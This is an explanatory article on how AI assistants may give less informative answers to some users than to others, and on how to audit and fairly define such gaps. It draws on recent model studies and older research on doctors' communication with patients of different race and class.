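# Differences in how much AI assistants tell different users: how to measure and correct them

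## What it means for an assistant to tell one user more than another

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, including health, law and money. They compose each answer from the request and any other information they have about the user, so two people with the same need can get answers that differ in how much useful information they contain. Researchers have begun to measure these differences, work out which are fair, and test ways to correct the rest. Older research on what doctors tell different patients provides a method for this work and some warnings.

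Suppose two people each measure their blood pressure at home, get 184 over 122, and feel well. The first types, "My home reading is 184/122 mmHg and I am asymptomatic. What is the recommended management?" The second types, "my blood pressure machine says 184 over 122 but i feel fine, what should i do".

The first person gets this answer: "A reading above 180/120 is in the severe range. Wait a few minutes and measure again. If it is still that high and you feel well, call your doctor. If you have chest or back pain, breathlessness, numbness, weakness, or trouble seeing or speaking, call 911." The second person gets this one: "That is a high reading, and it makes sense to want to know more. Blood pressure moves up and down through the day, and coffee, exercise or stress can all raise it for a while. Over the years high blood pressure can strain the heart, so it is worth keeping under control.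 A doctor can help you with that."

Both answers are invented, though the medical content of the first follows the American Heart Association's *Home Blood Pressure Measurement Instructions* (2025). Everything in the second answer is also true, but it omits the threshold that separates this reading from an ordinary high one, the symptoms that would make it an emergency, and the instruction to measure again and then call.

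The two answers differ in *informativeness*, which is how much correct, relevant and usable information an answer gives for the need behind the question. An *informativeness gap* is a measured difference in informativeness between answers to different users or groups. A gap is not necessarily unfair, since people sometimes need or ask for different things. In this example they do not, because the reading, the symptoms and the decision are the same.

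One accurate answer can be less informative than another. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put low-risk health questions to five general-purpose models. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, yet the answers varied in completeness and practical guidance. Refusals did not explain the variation either, since every model averaged 1.00 on a five-point scale where 1 means full engagement with the question. Scores for excessive disclaimers varied just as little. Xu and colleagues use the term *underinformative simplification* for an answer that is fluent and correct but leaves out or weakens content the user needs in order to judge or act.

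Length and tone are poor guides too, since the second blood pressure answer is longer and warmer. Reading difficulty isn't the problem either, because the first answer gives its threshold and warning signs in everyday words. The boundary between simplifying and telling less does blur when a text has to be made much simpler. *PlainMedScale* (2026), a collection of medical texts at several levels of difficulty, shows that simplifying involves leaving things out, and that whether an omission is acceptable depends on what the text is for. Even so, two of its German sources tell lay readers when a symptom needs medical attention and when a procedure is routine. The scoring rules in *MIRA* draw the line sensibly. An answer still counts as mostly informative if it softens an exact cut-off into an approximate range, but not if it replaces the cut-off with a phrase so vague that the reader can no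 longer judge the situation alone.

### How developers build an assistant

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Developers train it in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, including medical journals and parenting forums. The resulting model continues a text in the manner of what came before, which may not answer a question. In *instruction tuning*, they train it further on requests paired with good answers. The next stage is *preference training*, in which people, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and returns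 a single number, higher for the sort of answer people picked. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

A reward model has no separate record of what the user needed. If raters tend to prefer short, soothing replies to plainly worded questions, it will score such replies highly even if they omit a threshold the user needed. Pretraining could have a similar effect if plain questions in the training text mostly come with less detailed answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may treat plain wording as a sign of low expertise and cut medical content along with the jargon, but their experiment could not test this hypothesis.

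### How signals about the user reach the model

A language model receives information about the user in the same input sequence as the question, and anything in that sequence can shift the probabilities of the next word. A *user signal* is anything in the sequence that indicates something about the user.

The most basic signal about a user is the wording of the request. In *MIRA*, one version of a vaccination question refers to the "9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine" and another to the "9-type HPV shot". Dialect is also a signal, as is the name at the end of a letter that the user wants corrected. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models adjusted their answers to dialect markers and first names. Subject matter can be a signal too. The dialogues in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language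 Models* (2026) contain one cue in each of five user turns, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and never name the group that the cue suggests.

Many assistants also receive signals from outside the question, through profiles that users fill in or notes kept on past conversations. The experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026) imitated both by adding either summaries of a participant's earlier conversations or a description based on a questionnaire to the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The prompt for a question about blood pressure in June can therefore include a job that the user mentioned in March. The system prompts in that experiment told the model to use the stated facts and not to speculate beyond them, so the results cover only stated attributes and not those a model infers, which are harder to observe.

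Voice reaches the model by one of two routes. Some systems transcribe speech first, so that only the words survive. Others take in the sound itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, describe the usual design. An encoder cuts the recording into short windows and turns each into a list of numbers. The system then joins these lists to the ones that represent the written text:

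Z = [φₐ(xₐ) ‖ φₜ(xₜ)]

Here xₐ is the recording, xₜ the written text, φₐ and φₜ the two encoders, and ‖ means "placed end to end". The model predicts each word of its answer from Z and the words it has already produced, so pitch and accent can influence the answer in the same way as vocabulary.

### What models infer from text and voice

Ordinary conversations reveal a lot about the people in them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves and had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, infer country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false positives.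 The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation.

Wrong inferences about users matter as much as correct ones, because if an assistant tailors its answers to them, some users will get answers suited to someone else. In the ChatGPT histories, the model was more likely to infer that a user was male if they discussed technical topics, and American if they wrote fluent English. It labelled half of the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

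Models also differ in how readily they guess who is asking. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no personal clues, such as how to improve a credit score, and instructed them to infer the asker's gender, race, education, economic status and location. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. The guesses leaned male, white, urban and well educated. Because the prompt requested guesses, these rates don't measure how often models guess in ordinary use. A follow-up with three of the models comes closer to measuring that. Their answers to the question alone were slightly nearer in meaning to answers written for the gender they had guessed than to answers written for the other gender. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 to the answers written for men and 0.96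 to those written for women. These distances don't measure how informative the answers were.

Asking an assistant what it has inferred about a user is not a reliable way to find out. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models and trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. When the user talked about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe's rate of "Asian" readings for Gemma 2 9B rose from 7.4% to 98.8%. Yet when the simulated user asked about such traits, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Stating one's identity at the start helped, but not always. With Llama 3.1 8B, when users stated their gender and then talked about topics stereotyped for another, the probe's reading was wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

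Gender is by far the easiest attribute to infer from voice. Wang and colleagues found that nine open models identified gender with an average accuracy of 93%, compared with 26% for both accent and income and 15% for education. The low figures are partly due to refusals, particularly for income.

It is less clear whether models act on what they detect. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played eight models matched recordings of men and women speaking the same words and had the models choose a profession or an adjective for the speaker. Several made stereotyped choices, and those that detected gender most accurately did so most strongly. The effect was mostly larger with voice than with a text version that had a male or female first name attached. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices of profession, the log odds ratio was 0.63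 from voice and 0.23 from text, where 0 means no link to gender.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from eight speech models, only one of which was also in the earlier set. Most of these models recognised gender well but made little use of it, and they behaved much the same with a recording as with its transcript. A written statement of the speaker's age had a far larger effect, raising stereotyped choices for elderly speakers by about 20 percentage points. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because a first name is a weaker hint than a plain statement, but they leave open how much the voice adds by itself.

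Commercial systems may rely even more on the words. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had synthetic voices with five accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands to four such systems. Three of the four mostly named the country in the passage as the speaker's accent, although human listeners identified the true accent in 19 of 25 judgments. Wording is therefore the better place to start for someone with limited time to test an assistant. None of these voice experiments scored how complete an answer was, so they show that assistants can pick up cues about the speaker, but not that anyone learns less as a result.

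### Audits and the comparison with medical visits

An *audit* can settle that second point. The auditor sends a planned set of requests to a working system, records the answers, scores them against rules written beforehand, and compares the scores, without needing access to the model's internals. For differences between users, the basic unit is the *matched pair*, two requests with the same underlying need that differ only in a user signal, like the two questions about blood pressure. Xu and colleagues varied the language, formality and signs of health literacy in 60 health questions, while two medically trained authors checked that every rewrite kept the same clinical content. An audit can show that a signal changes the answers, but not which stage of training is responsible or whether the difference is unfair.

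Medical visits are the closest well-studied parallel. The doctor knows far more than the patient, including what the patient ought to ask. Researchers have recorded visits and coded them line by line, and found that doctors tell some patients more than others. Patients can get more information by asking questions or voicing a worry, and so can users of an assistant. In both settings, this favours people who already know something about the subject. The person who typed the plain blood pressure question, for example, can hardly ask about a threshold that nobody has mentioned.

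The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a doctor with a full waiting room has a reason to cut an explanation short, and an assistant does not. Doctors also differ from one another, so a patient who learns little from one may do better with the next. A single model serves millions of people, so a small bias in its answers is repeated for all of them, and one correction can reach them all.

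The last difference makes an assistant easier to audit than a doctor. A visit to a doctor happens only once, and no two patients have quite the same illness, but an auditor can send an assistant the same request a hundred times and change a single word. The repetition is necessary because answers vary by chance. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and compared pairs of answers about a treatment. Two answers to the identical question agreed on the direction of the evidence only about 76% of the time. When one question in the pair had a positive slant and the other a negative one, agreement fell to 72%. Chance alone produced far more disagreement than the change of wording added, so an auditor who compared only one answer to each wording could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the wording.

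## What coded recordings of medical visits found

Researchers who study how doctors talk to patients record many visits, count what each person says, and compare the counts between groups. Over several decades of these studies, doctors have mostly given more information to white patients and to patients with more education or money. In many of the studies, those patients also asked more questions and talked more, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference began with the doctor.

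### How researchers code a visit

Researchers start with an audio or video recording. In many studies someone transcribes it, although coders can apply some systems directly to the recording. The coders then divide the talk into *utterances*, stretches short enough to do only one thing. One widely used scheme is the Roter Interaction Analysis System, which Debra Roter first used in 1977. An utterance in this system conveys a single thought and may be as short as one word, according to *Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS)*, a description by EACH, an international association for healthcare communication. Coders often split a compound sentence at the conjunction.

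Suppose a doctor says, "The scan shows a spot on your lung, and we need a biopsy to find out what it is." The coder counts two utterances that give information. If the patient replies that she is scared and asks whether the spot could be a scar, the coder adds one concern and one question.

Roter's system assigns each utterance to exactly one of about 40 categories, most of which apply to both speakers. Some categories cover medical talk, such as questions about symptoms or information about treatment, and others cover emotional talk, such as reassurance and empathy. Because the coding describes the whole conversation, researchers can use it to study, for example, small talk or the share of the visit that the doctor spends talking.

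The communication researcher Richard Street and his colleagues developed a narrower scheme for coding patients' *participation*, meaning what they do to draw out information. It counts three kinds of utterance: questions, expressions of concern or other negative feelings, and assertive statements, such as an opinion or a preference. "Could it be a scar?" and "I'd rather not have surgery" both count, but "My appointment was at ten" does not.

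Two coders can interpret the same sentence differently, so in a careful study a second person codes some of the visits too. The researchers then calculate how well the two agree, often with a statistic called kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Verlinde, De Laender and colleagues (2012), in *The social gradient in doctor-patient communication*, list such figures for many of the studies they reviewed. In one of Street's studies, of 41 primary care patients, agreement was 0.84 for dividing the talk into utterances, 0.96 for recognizing patients' questions and 0.75 for recognizing their expressions of feeling. Questions are probably easier to code than feelings because they have a recognizable form, whereas a worry may be audible only in someone's tone.

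Finally, the researchers compare the average counts for different groups of patients. They usually adjust for other differences between the groups, such as age or health, and for similarities among visits to the same doctor.

### Black and white patients in a lung clinic

Gordon, Street and colleagues (2006), in *Racial Differences in Doctors' Information-Giving and Patients' Participation*, studied 137 patients who had lung cancer or a suspicious spot on the lung. The patients were visiting thoracic surgery or oncology clinics at one large Veterans Affairs hospital in the southern United States to hear a first recommendation about treatment. The researchers taped the visits between 2001 and 2004. They counted the utterances in which doctors gave information and measured how much patients and their companions participated.

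| Average per visit | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's information-giving utterances | 49.3 | 87.3 |
| Participation utterances by patient and companions | 21.4 | 37.2 |
| Information utterances per participation utterance | 2.30 | 2.35 |

The first two rows are the published averages. Black patients received 44% less information than white patients by this count, and they and their companions made 42% fewer participation utterances. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (P < .001 for both). The two groups were similar in age, gender, marital status and health.

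The third row is the first divided by the second. Doctors gave about 2.3 utterances of information for each question, concern or assertion, whatever the patient's race. If Black patients had participated as much as white patients and doctors had continued to respond at the same rate, Black patients would have received about 86 utterances (37.2 × 2.30), and the gap would have shrunk from 38 to about 2.

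This arithmetic is rough, because it uses only group averages. Gordon and colleagues made a better check by fitting a regression model to the individual visits. A model of this kind has the form:

information = a + b × race + c × participation + d × other factors + doctor effect + chance

The doctor effect gives each doctor a separate baseline, since some doctors explain more to everybody. b is the difference in how much information doctors gave Black and white patients who participated equally and were alike on the other factors. Once the model included participation, race no longer predicted how much information the doctor gave (P = .54). If race made no difference among such patients, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 54% of samples.

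Gordon and colleagues also found that patients whose doctor was of another race received less information and participated less than those whose doctor was of the same race. Here too, the difference in information was no longer significant after adjustment.

This doesn't show that b is zero, because a study of 137 patients could easily miss a moderate difference, especially if they saw only a few doctors. Street and Gordon published a related study of 65 lung cancer visits in the same year. The review *Supportive Outpatient-Provider Communication* reports that it included 17 clinicians, nine of them surgeons still in specialist training. Of the 65 patients, 62 were men. In samples like these, the habits of a few individuals can strongly affect the results.

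The ratios may be equal because patients who ask more are told more. They would also be equal if white patients had longer visits for some unrelated reason, since a longer visit contains more of everything. The participation count also includes what companions said, and Black patients were somewhat less likely to bring a companion (P = .06), so the count may partly reflect how many people were in the room.

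The most useful lesson for someone auditing an assistant is that a gap in information can have two sources. Doctors may respond differently to the same prompt from different patients, or they may respond the same way to patients who prompt less. Gordon and colleagues found evidence mainly of the second. Whether the gap is fair depends on why some patients prompt less.

### Patients with less education or money

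Verlinde and colleagues looked for the same pattern by social class. They searched for studies published from 1965 to 2011 and kept 20 that compared doctors' communication with patients of different income, education or occupation. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers did not pool their results, but most found that doctors gave patients of higher social class more information and explanation and involved them more in decisions. One of the 20, by Hall and colleagues, was itself a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, and also found that these patients received more information.

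Several of the studies offer evidence on whether patients' participation explains the difference. In Street's study of 41 patients, more educated patients received more information about their diagnosis and health. Doctors also gave more information to patients who asked questions, gave opinions or showed their feelings. More educated patients were more expressive and assertive, though they did not ask more questions. In Street's second study, of 115 parents at children's consultations, more educated parents did ask more questions. The parents' communication explained more of the doctors' behavior than the parents' personal characteristics did. The results of both studies are consistent with the findings from the lung clinic.

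Pendleton and Bochner's study fits less well with the idea that doctors tell some patients more only because those patients ask more questions. They videotaped 79 primary care consultations and distinguished four types of information-giving, including explanations that the doctor volunteered. Patients of higher social class received significantly more volunteered explanations, and differences in their medical problems did not account for this. The sample was small, and Verlinde and colleagues found no information on how reliable the coding was, which weakens the result. Even so, the study measured differences in volunteered information, the part of the gap that matters most for a person who doesn't know what to ask.

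A larger study suggests that both doctors and patients contribute to the differences. Siminoff and colleagues applied the Roter system to recordings of 405 patients in oncology practices. Doctors talked more about biomedical topics with patients who had higher incomes and more education, and those patients asked more questions and more often volunteered information about themselves. With poorer and less educated patients, doctors spent more of their talk asking about the disease and medical history, so the total amount a doctor talks can overstate how much the patient is told.

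Doctors also influence how much patients participate. Street and colleagues combined recordings of 279 patients from primary care, lung cancer and lupus clinics. Patients with at least some college education asked more questions and were more assertive, but did not voice more concerns. Patients of any background participated more when the doctor invited their views or spoke supportively. In Street's study of 41 patients, the more educated ones received more of these invitations. If doctors invite some patients to speak more often than others, a statistical model that adjusts for participation removes part of the doctor's contribution to the gap.

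Stewart's study of 140 audiotaped visits found a pattern similar to that in the two blood pressure answers. Doctors were more likely to explain the reasons for a prescription to patients with a university degree, and they offered more emotional support to patients with less education. Support is valuable, but it does not replace an explanation of what a drug is for. However, Hall and colleagues' meta-analysis found no link between social class and doctors' emotional talk, though only three of the 20 studies examined that kind of talk.

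### Studies that asked patients

Some studies in the review used surveys instead of recordings, and their results are more mixed. Piette and Schillinger interviewed 752 people with diabetes by telephone and found that those with less education reported better communication from their doctors, both in general and about diabetes. Verlinde and colleagues suggest that these patients may have expected less or felt uncomfortable criticizing a doctor, or that doctors may have spent more time on patients who seemed to need more help. If the last explanation is right, the difference is one that most people would want.

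Interviews cannot separate these explanations, and there is good reason to doubt that patients' impressions match the recordings. *Patient-Provider Communication*, Cooper and Roter's review of research on race and medical visits, found that patients' reports disagreed with audiotapes of their visits. Fiscella and colleagues directly observed doctors' visits with 2,538 patients. With less educated patients, doctors spent a smaller share of the visit answering questions, finding out what the patient knew, and negotiating. The visits met fewer of these patients' expectations, yet these patients were as satisfied as the others.

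In a questionnaire study by Martin and colleagues with 1,972 patients, doctors reported listening and explaining more to patients of higher social class, but the patients reported no such difference. A patient who gets a thin explanation has no fuller one to compare it with. The same is true of someone reading a single answer from an AI assistant, so user ratings are a poor substitute for scoring the answers.

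Large surveys do sometimes detect a gap. DeVoe and colleagues analyzed answers from about 16,700 people in a national American survey and found that the poorest were less likely to report that their doctors always explained things in a way they understood, while education made no independent difference.

Murray and colleagues' telephone survey of 3,209 American households gives some reason to doubt that less educated patients are told less because they want to know less. People of lower status were less likely to want to share decisions with the doctor, and more often preferred to leave the decision to the doctor or to make it themselves. But patients who want the doctor to decide may still want to be informed, and people who had not finished high school were less likely than those with advanced degrees to report having enough information to make the right decision.

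### Same doctor or different doctors

A group can receive less information because each doctor tells its members less than other patients, or because its members see doctors who tell everybody less. Bao, Fox and Escarce (2007), in *Socioeconomic and Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Discussion of Cancer Screening*, separated these two causes. They used surveys of 5,978 patients aged 50 to 80 and of their 191 primary care doctors in Southern California. They measured separately whether the doctor had ever talked to the patient about screening tests for colorectal, breast and prostate cancer.

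The first analysis compared patients by education, income and race without regard to who their doctor was. The second added a separate baseline for each doctor, so it compared only patients of the same doctor. Any difference that remains in the second analysis must arise within doctors' practices.

Less educated patients were less likely to have discussed any of the tests, and most of that difference remained among patients of the same doctor. According to Verlinde and colleagues, college graduates had discussed the colorectal and prostate tests at more than twice the rate of patients who had not finished high school. (Their summary table reverses this result, but their text and the original abstract agree on it.) Differences by income were less consistent and arose mainly because richer and poorer patients saw different doctors. Black women, however, were much more likely than white women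 with the same doctor to have discussed mammograms.

The education result is closer to the case of a single assistant that answers everyone. The income result is more like a market in which some people can pay for a better model. The two problems need different remedies, since training one doctor to treat all patients alike doesn't help people who never see that doctor.

### A recent study of children's surgery

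Most of these recordings are decades old. Lowe, Beach and colleagues (2025) provide newer ones in *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations*. At five Johns Hopkins clinics between 2016 and 2023, they recorded first consultations about children's tonsil or adenoid removal, hernia repair, or circumcision. Of the visits, 87% were about tonsils or adenoids. The analysis compared 63 Black and 90 white parents, who saw 22 clinicians in all. A coder with more than ten years of experience sorted every statement into one of 37 Roter categories.

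The visits lasted about the same time, averaging 17.2 minutes with Black parents and 18.0 with white parents. But clinicians made 1.8 statements for each statement by a Black parent and 1.4 for each by a white parent. The difference was still 0.4 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7) after adjustment for the parents' age, gender, insurance and education. The adjustment matters because only 18 of 61 Black parents had at least a four-year degree, compared with 59 of 90 white parents.

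The ratio of clinician to parent talk can rise because clinicians talk more or because parents talk less, and the study's data are not enough to tell which happened. In the raw averages, Black parents made 141 statements per visit and white parents made 163, while clinicians made 221 with Black parents and 205 with white parents. Only the difference between the parents was statistically significant. After full adjustment, the best estimates were 8.5 fewer statements by Black parents and 32 more by their clinicians, but both were too uncertain to rule out no difference.

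The count of clinician statements includes questions, reassurance, small talk and remarks as brief as "Right.", so more clinician talk doesn't necessarily mean more information. Roter's system has separate codes for medical and treatment information, but Lowe and colleagues report these only as part of a broader ratio of emotional and partnership talk to task talk, which was 0.4 for both groups. Their results therefore don't show whether Black parents received more information than white parents, less, or the same amount. They also don't contradict the lung clinic study, in which Gordon and colleagues counted only the utterances in which doctors gave information.

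Verbal invitations to speak do not seem to explain why Black parents spoke less in this study. Clinicians asked for opinions, checked understanding, paraphrased and showed interest about equally often with both groups, an average of 37 times per visit. They made less small talk with Black parents (3.9 statements compared with 6.0), but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment. Lowe and colleagues suggest that small talk builds rapport and encourages people to speak up, but they could not test this with their data.

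The coding also calls for some caution, because one person did all of it and could often hear cues to a parent's race on the recording. Lowe and colleagues did not yet have figures on how consistently this coder applied the categories. The ratings of parents' warmth and engagement call for particular caution because they depend most on the coder's judgment. These ratings were lower for Black parents before adjustment for education.

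The averages also show why the earlier arithmetic for the lung clinic can only be approximate. Dividing the average number of clinician statements by the average number of parent statements gives 1.57 for Black parents and 1.26 for white parents. Calculating a ratio for each visit and then averaging gives 1.8 and 1.4, because visits in which a parent hardly speaks have very high ratios that raise the average. Anyone measuring how much information people get per question should calculate it separately for each conversation.

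### Content and cause

All of these counts give every utterance the same weight. "This is a very common operation" and "Call us at once if she starts bleeding" each add one to the total, though only the second could save a child's life. Totals also don't show what was discussed, so two patients with the same count may have heard about different things. Taira and colleagues surveyed 6,549 employees and found that, among patients whose habits put them at risk, doctors talked more about diet and exercise with those on high incomes and more about smoking with those on low incomes.

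Counts still partly predict what patients learn. Inui, Carter and Kukull compared how well talk coded with Roter's system, Bales's and Stiles's predicted the results of the visit. Roter's was the best of the three at predicting patients' knowledge, but it accounted for only 41% of the variation between patients, or 27% on an adjusted measure. An auditor can do better with an AI assistant by asking questions for which the points a good answer must contain are already known, then checking the answers for each point.

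The causes are harder to establish. Cooper and Roter describe three ways a patient's background could become linked to a doctor's behavior, all of which would produce the same gap in utterance counts. First, doctor and patient may misread each other because they follow different norms of conversation. For this explanation, Cooper and Roter cite a 1985 paper by the physician and sociologist Howard Waitzkin, who argued that working-class patients tend to signal what they want indirectly, so a doctor can miss a request for information. Second, doctors may be responding appropriately to real differences in what patients expect. Third, doctors may be acting on stereotypes.

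Cooper and Roter report direct evidence that doctors hold such stereotypes, from a study in which van Ryn and Burke surveyed doctors and patients after heart examinations. Doctors rated Black patients as less intelligent and less likely to follow medical advice, even after adjustment for factors such as the patients' health and assertiveness. Patients' social and economic status affected the ratings more broadly than race did. The study did not measure whether the doctors also told these patients less.

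Recordings alone cannot separate the three explanations, because doctor and patient respond to each other. A patient may ask little because the doctor seems hurried, and the doctor may explain little because the patient seems uninterested. Statistical adjustment cannot show who started the pattern.

In an experiment that Cooper and Roter describe, Krupat and colleagues showed doctors videotapes of women seeking care for breast cancer. The women varied in background, general health and assertiveness, and the researchers assigned the tapes to doctors at random. Doctors were more likely to order the full set of tests for how far the cancer had spread when a Black woman or a woman of low social status was assertive. Assertiveness made no such difference for white women or women of high status.

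The outcome was a decision about tests, so the experiment does not show what the doctors would have told these women. But it casts doubt on the assumption, in models like the one for the lung clinic, that participation has the same effect, c, on everyone. A single number will mislead if speaking up changes the outcome for some people and not for others. The same could happen with an assistant, so an auditor should vary both how insistently a user asks and who the user appears to be.

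## Decide which differences are justified

Before collecting any answers, an auditor needs a rule for telling fair differences from unfair ones. A pregnant woman and a 70-year-old man who ask about the same painkiller need to know different things, so one may well get a fuller answer for good reason. Health researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. They usually estimate how much of a difference comes from patients' needs and wishes, and treat the rest as unfair.

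### The definition used in health care

*Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the US Institute of Medicine, defines a *disparity* as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that does not come from clinical need, patients' preferences, the appropriateness of a treatment, or access-related factors such as insurance. The remaining differences come from the way health systems and the law operate and from discrimination, which the report defines to include stereotyping and doctors' uncertainty as well as prejudice. A doctor who finds a patient's account hard to follow relies more on prior beliefs about patients of that age, class or race, and the treatment then fits the patient less well. An AI assistant could make the same mistake when a request is unclear.

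The committee added in a footnote that preferences count only if they rest on "a full and accurate understanding of treatment options". If a patient turns down surgery because nobody explained it properly, the refusal may be part of the disparity. The committee accepted that doctors' explanations and patients' preferences shape each other, but found it useful to analyze them separately. It also doubted that preferences explain much. In a small number of studies, minority patients refused recommended treatment more often than white patients, but the differences were generally small and did not fully account for the gaps in care.

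Under this definition, an assistant's *unjust gap* is the part of its informativeness gap that remains after an auditor accounts for differences in users' needs and freely stated preferences.

McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) turned the Institute's definition into a calculation. Using a national survey of 9,585 people, they estimated how much outpatient mental health care Black and Latino Americans would use if they were as healthy as white Americans but otherwise unchanged. *Measuring Trends in Mental Health Care Disparities, 2000–2004* (Cook, McGuire and Miranda, 2007) explains a simplified version of the method, called "rank and replace". Researchers fit a model that predicts the use of care from health, income, education, insurance and other factors. They rank the people in each group by a health score, then give each Black or Latino person the score of the white person at the same rank,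 leaving income, education and insurance unchanged. The disparity is the difference between the care the model predicts for this hypothetical group and the care white people received.

Income stays unchanged because a shortfall in care that comes from being poorer is still a shortfall. McGuire and colleagues therefore found larger disparities than rival methods produced. The definition can also affect whether disparities seem to be growing. Cook and colleagues found that, by the Institute's definition, the gap between Black and white Americans in using any mental health care widened between 2000–2001 and 2003–2004, but a comparison of plain averages showed no such trend.

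These calculations often leave out preference because surveys rarely record it. Cook and colleagues adjusted for health and for characteristics linked to it, such as age, but not for what people wanted. A later study of dementia diagnosis, *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, also adjusted for need, using age, gender, other illnesses, cognition and difficulty with daily tasks, but not for preference. Someone auditing an assistant can control for preference, because they write the requests and can state the same preference in all of them.

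The definition did not settle how to measure equity. The National Academies' follow-up report, *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), found that unequal treatment persisted and that many measures of equity still varied widely. Two audits of the same assistant could easily disagree because they measure equity differently, so each needs to state its definition.

### Sorting the reasons for a difference

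Duan, Meng and colleagues (2008) generalize the Institute's idea in *Disparities in defining disparities*. Researchers sort the possible reasons for a difference into allowable ones, which can justify it, and non-allowable ones. The sorting should depend on the study's purpose. Insurance is allowable in a study of what doctors do during a visit, because doctors don't choose their patients' insurance. It is non-allowable in a study of a whole health system, which should be responsible for the people it fails to reach. Similarly, if some users pay for a stronger model, an audit of one model can ignore differences that result from payment, but an audit of how well a company serves the public should count them.

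For assistants it helps to have three groups of reasons: allowed, disallowed and disputed.

An assistant may tell users different things when a fact about them changes what they need to know, such as a pregnancy, kidney disease, or the country whose law applies. It may also follow a wish that the user states freely and with some idea of what the assistant will leave out, and it may take into account knowledge that the user claims to have ("I know the warning signs, I just need the dose").

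The disallowed reasons include a guess about the user's group from a name or dialect, the spelling and formality of the request, and assumptions about what certain kinds of people like or can understand. Disputed reasons, such as a stated profession or the number of questions a user asks, give some information about what the user needs but also correlate with advantage.

A study of restaurant recommendations offers a practical way to test whether an allowed reason explains a difference. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, gave five models a list of 100 real restaurants for each of 304 neighborhoods in American cities. The models picked ten from each list for 320 invented users, who differed in income, age, sex and whether they lived nearby. The restaurants picked for the highest-income users had 117% higher spending per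 transaction and 37% fewer visits than those picked for the lowest-income users.

Richer people can afford more, so some of this may be useful tailoring. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same generous budget in every prompt, which should have removed the differences if ability to pay explained them. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences between groups of users remained, and the restaurants recommended to the highest-income users still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the lowest-income users.

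Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining differences as bias. But users with the same budget can still differ in taste, and people with high incomes may on average prefer expensive restaurants. The stronger objection to the models' choices is that the models had no evidence of what each user liked, so they relied on an expectation about a group. Everyone got ten names, so the study measured which restaurants people heard about, not how much they learned. But the same method works for informativeness. Researchers can put the allowed reason into every prompt in identical words, then measure how much of the gap remains.

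### When a user asks less

Participation is the hardest disputed reason to judge. An auditor may find, as Gordon and colleagues did at the lung clinic, that participation accounts for most of a gap. The auditor must then decide whether that part of the gap is unfair, and it helps to measure its size first.

Suppose an auditor scores conversations about a new medicine against a *content checklist*, a list fixed in advance of the points a good answer must contain. This one has ten points. Users who write formally get five of them in the first answer, ask three follow-up questions, and get one more point from each, so they end with eight. Users who write plainly get four points in the first answer, ask one follow-up question, and end with five. The gap of three points divides as follows:

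total gap = (5 − 4) + 1 × (3 − 1) = 1 + 2

One point of the three-point gap appears in the first answer, before users ask any follow-up questions. The other two points come from differences in how much users participate in the conversation.

The gap divides this neatly only because each follow-up question gains everyone the same amount. Suppose instead that each question gains formal writers one point and plain writers half a point. Plain writers then end with 4.5 points, and the gap is 3.5. If plain writers asked three questions, as formal writers do, they would reach 5.5 and the gap would shrink by one point. If formal writers asked only one question, they would fall to six and the gap would shrink by two. So participation accounts for either one or two points of the gap, depending on which group's behavior the auditor imagines changing.

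Naimi and colleagues (2016) set out the conditions for interpreting a split like this causally. In a regression like the one for the lung clinic, participation must have the same effect in both groups, and a person's group must not influence any other factor that affects both participation and the outcome. Knowledge of the subject probably violates the second condition, because it depends on schooling, leads people to ask questions, and affects the wording that the assistant responds to.

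Researchers need fewer assumptions to estimate the gap that would remain if everyone participated to the same degree. Naimi and colleagues call this a counterfactual disparity measure. Researchers have to estimate it for real patients, but an auditor can measure it directly for an assistant by sending the same number of scripted follow-up questions for every user. In the example with unequal gains, the gap is 1 point with no follow-up questions, 1.5 with one, and 2.5 with three.

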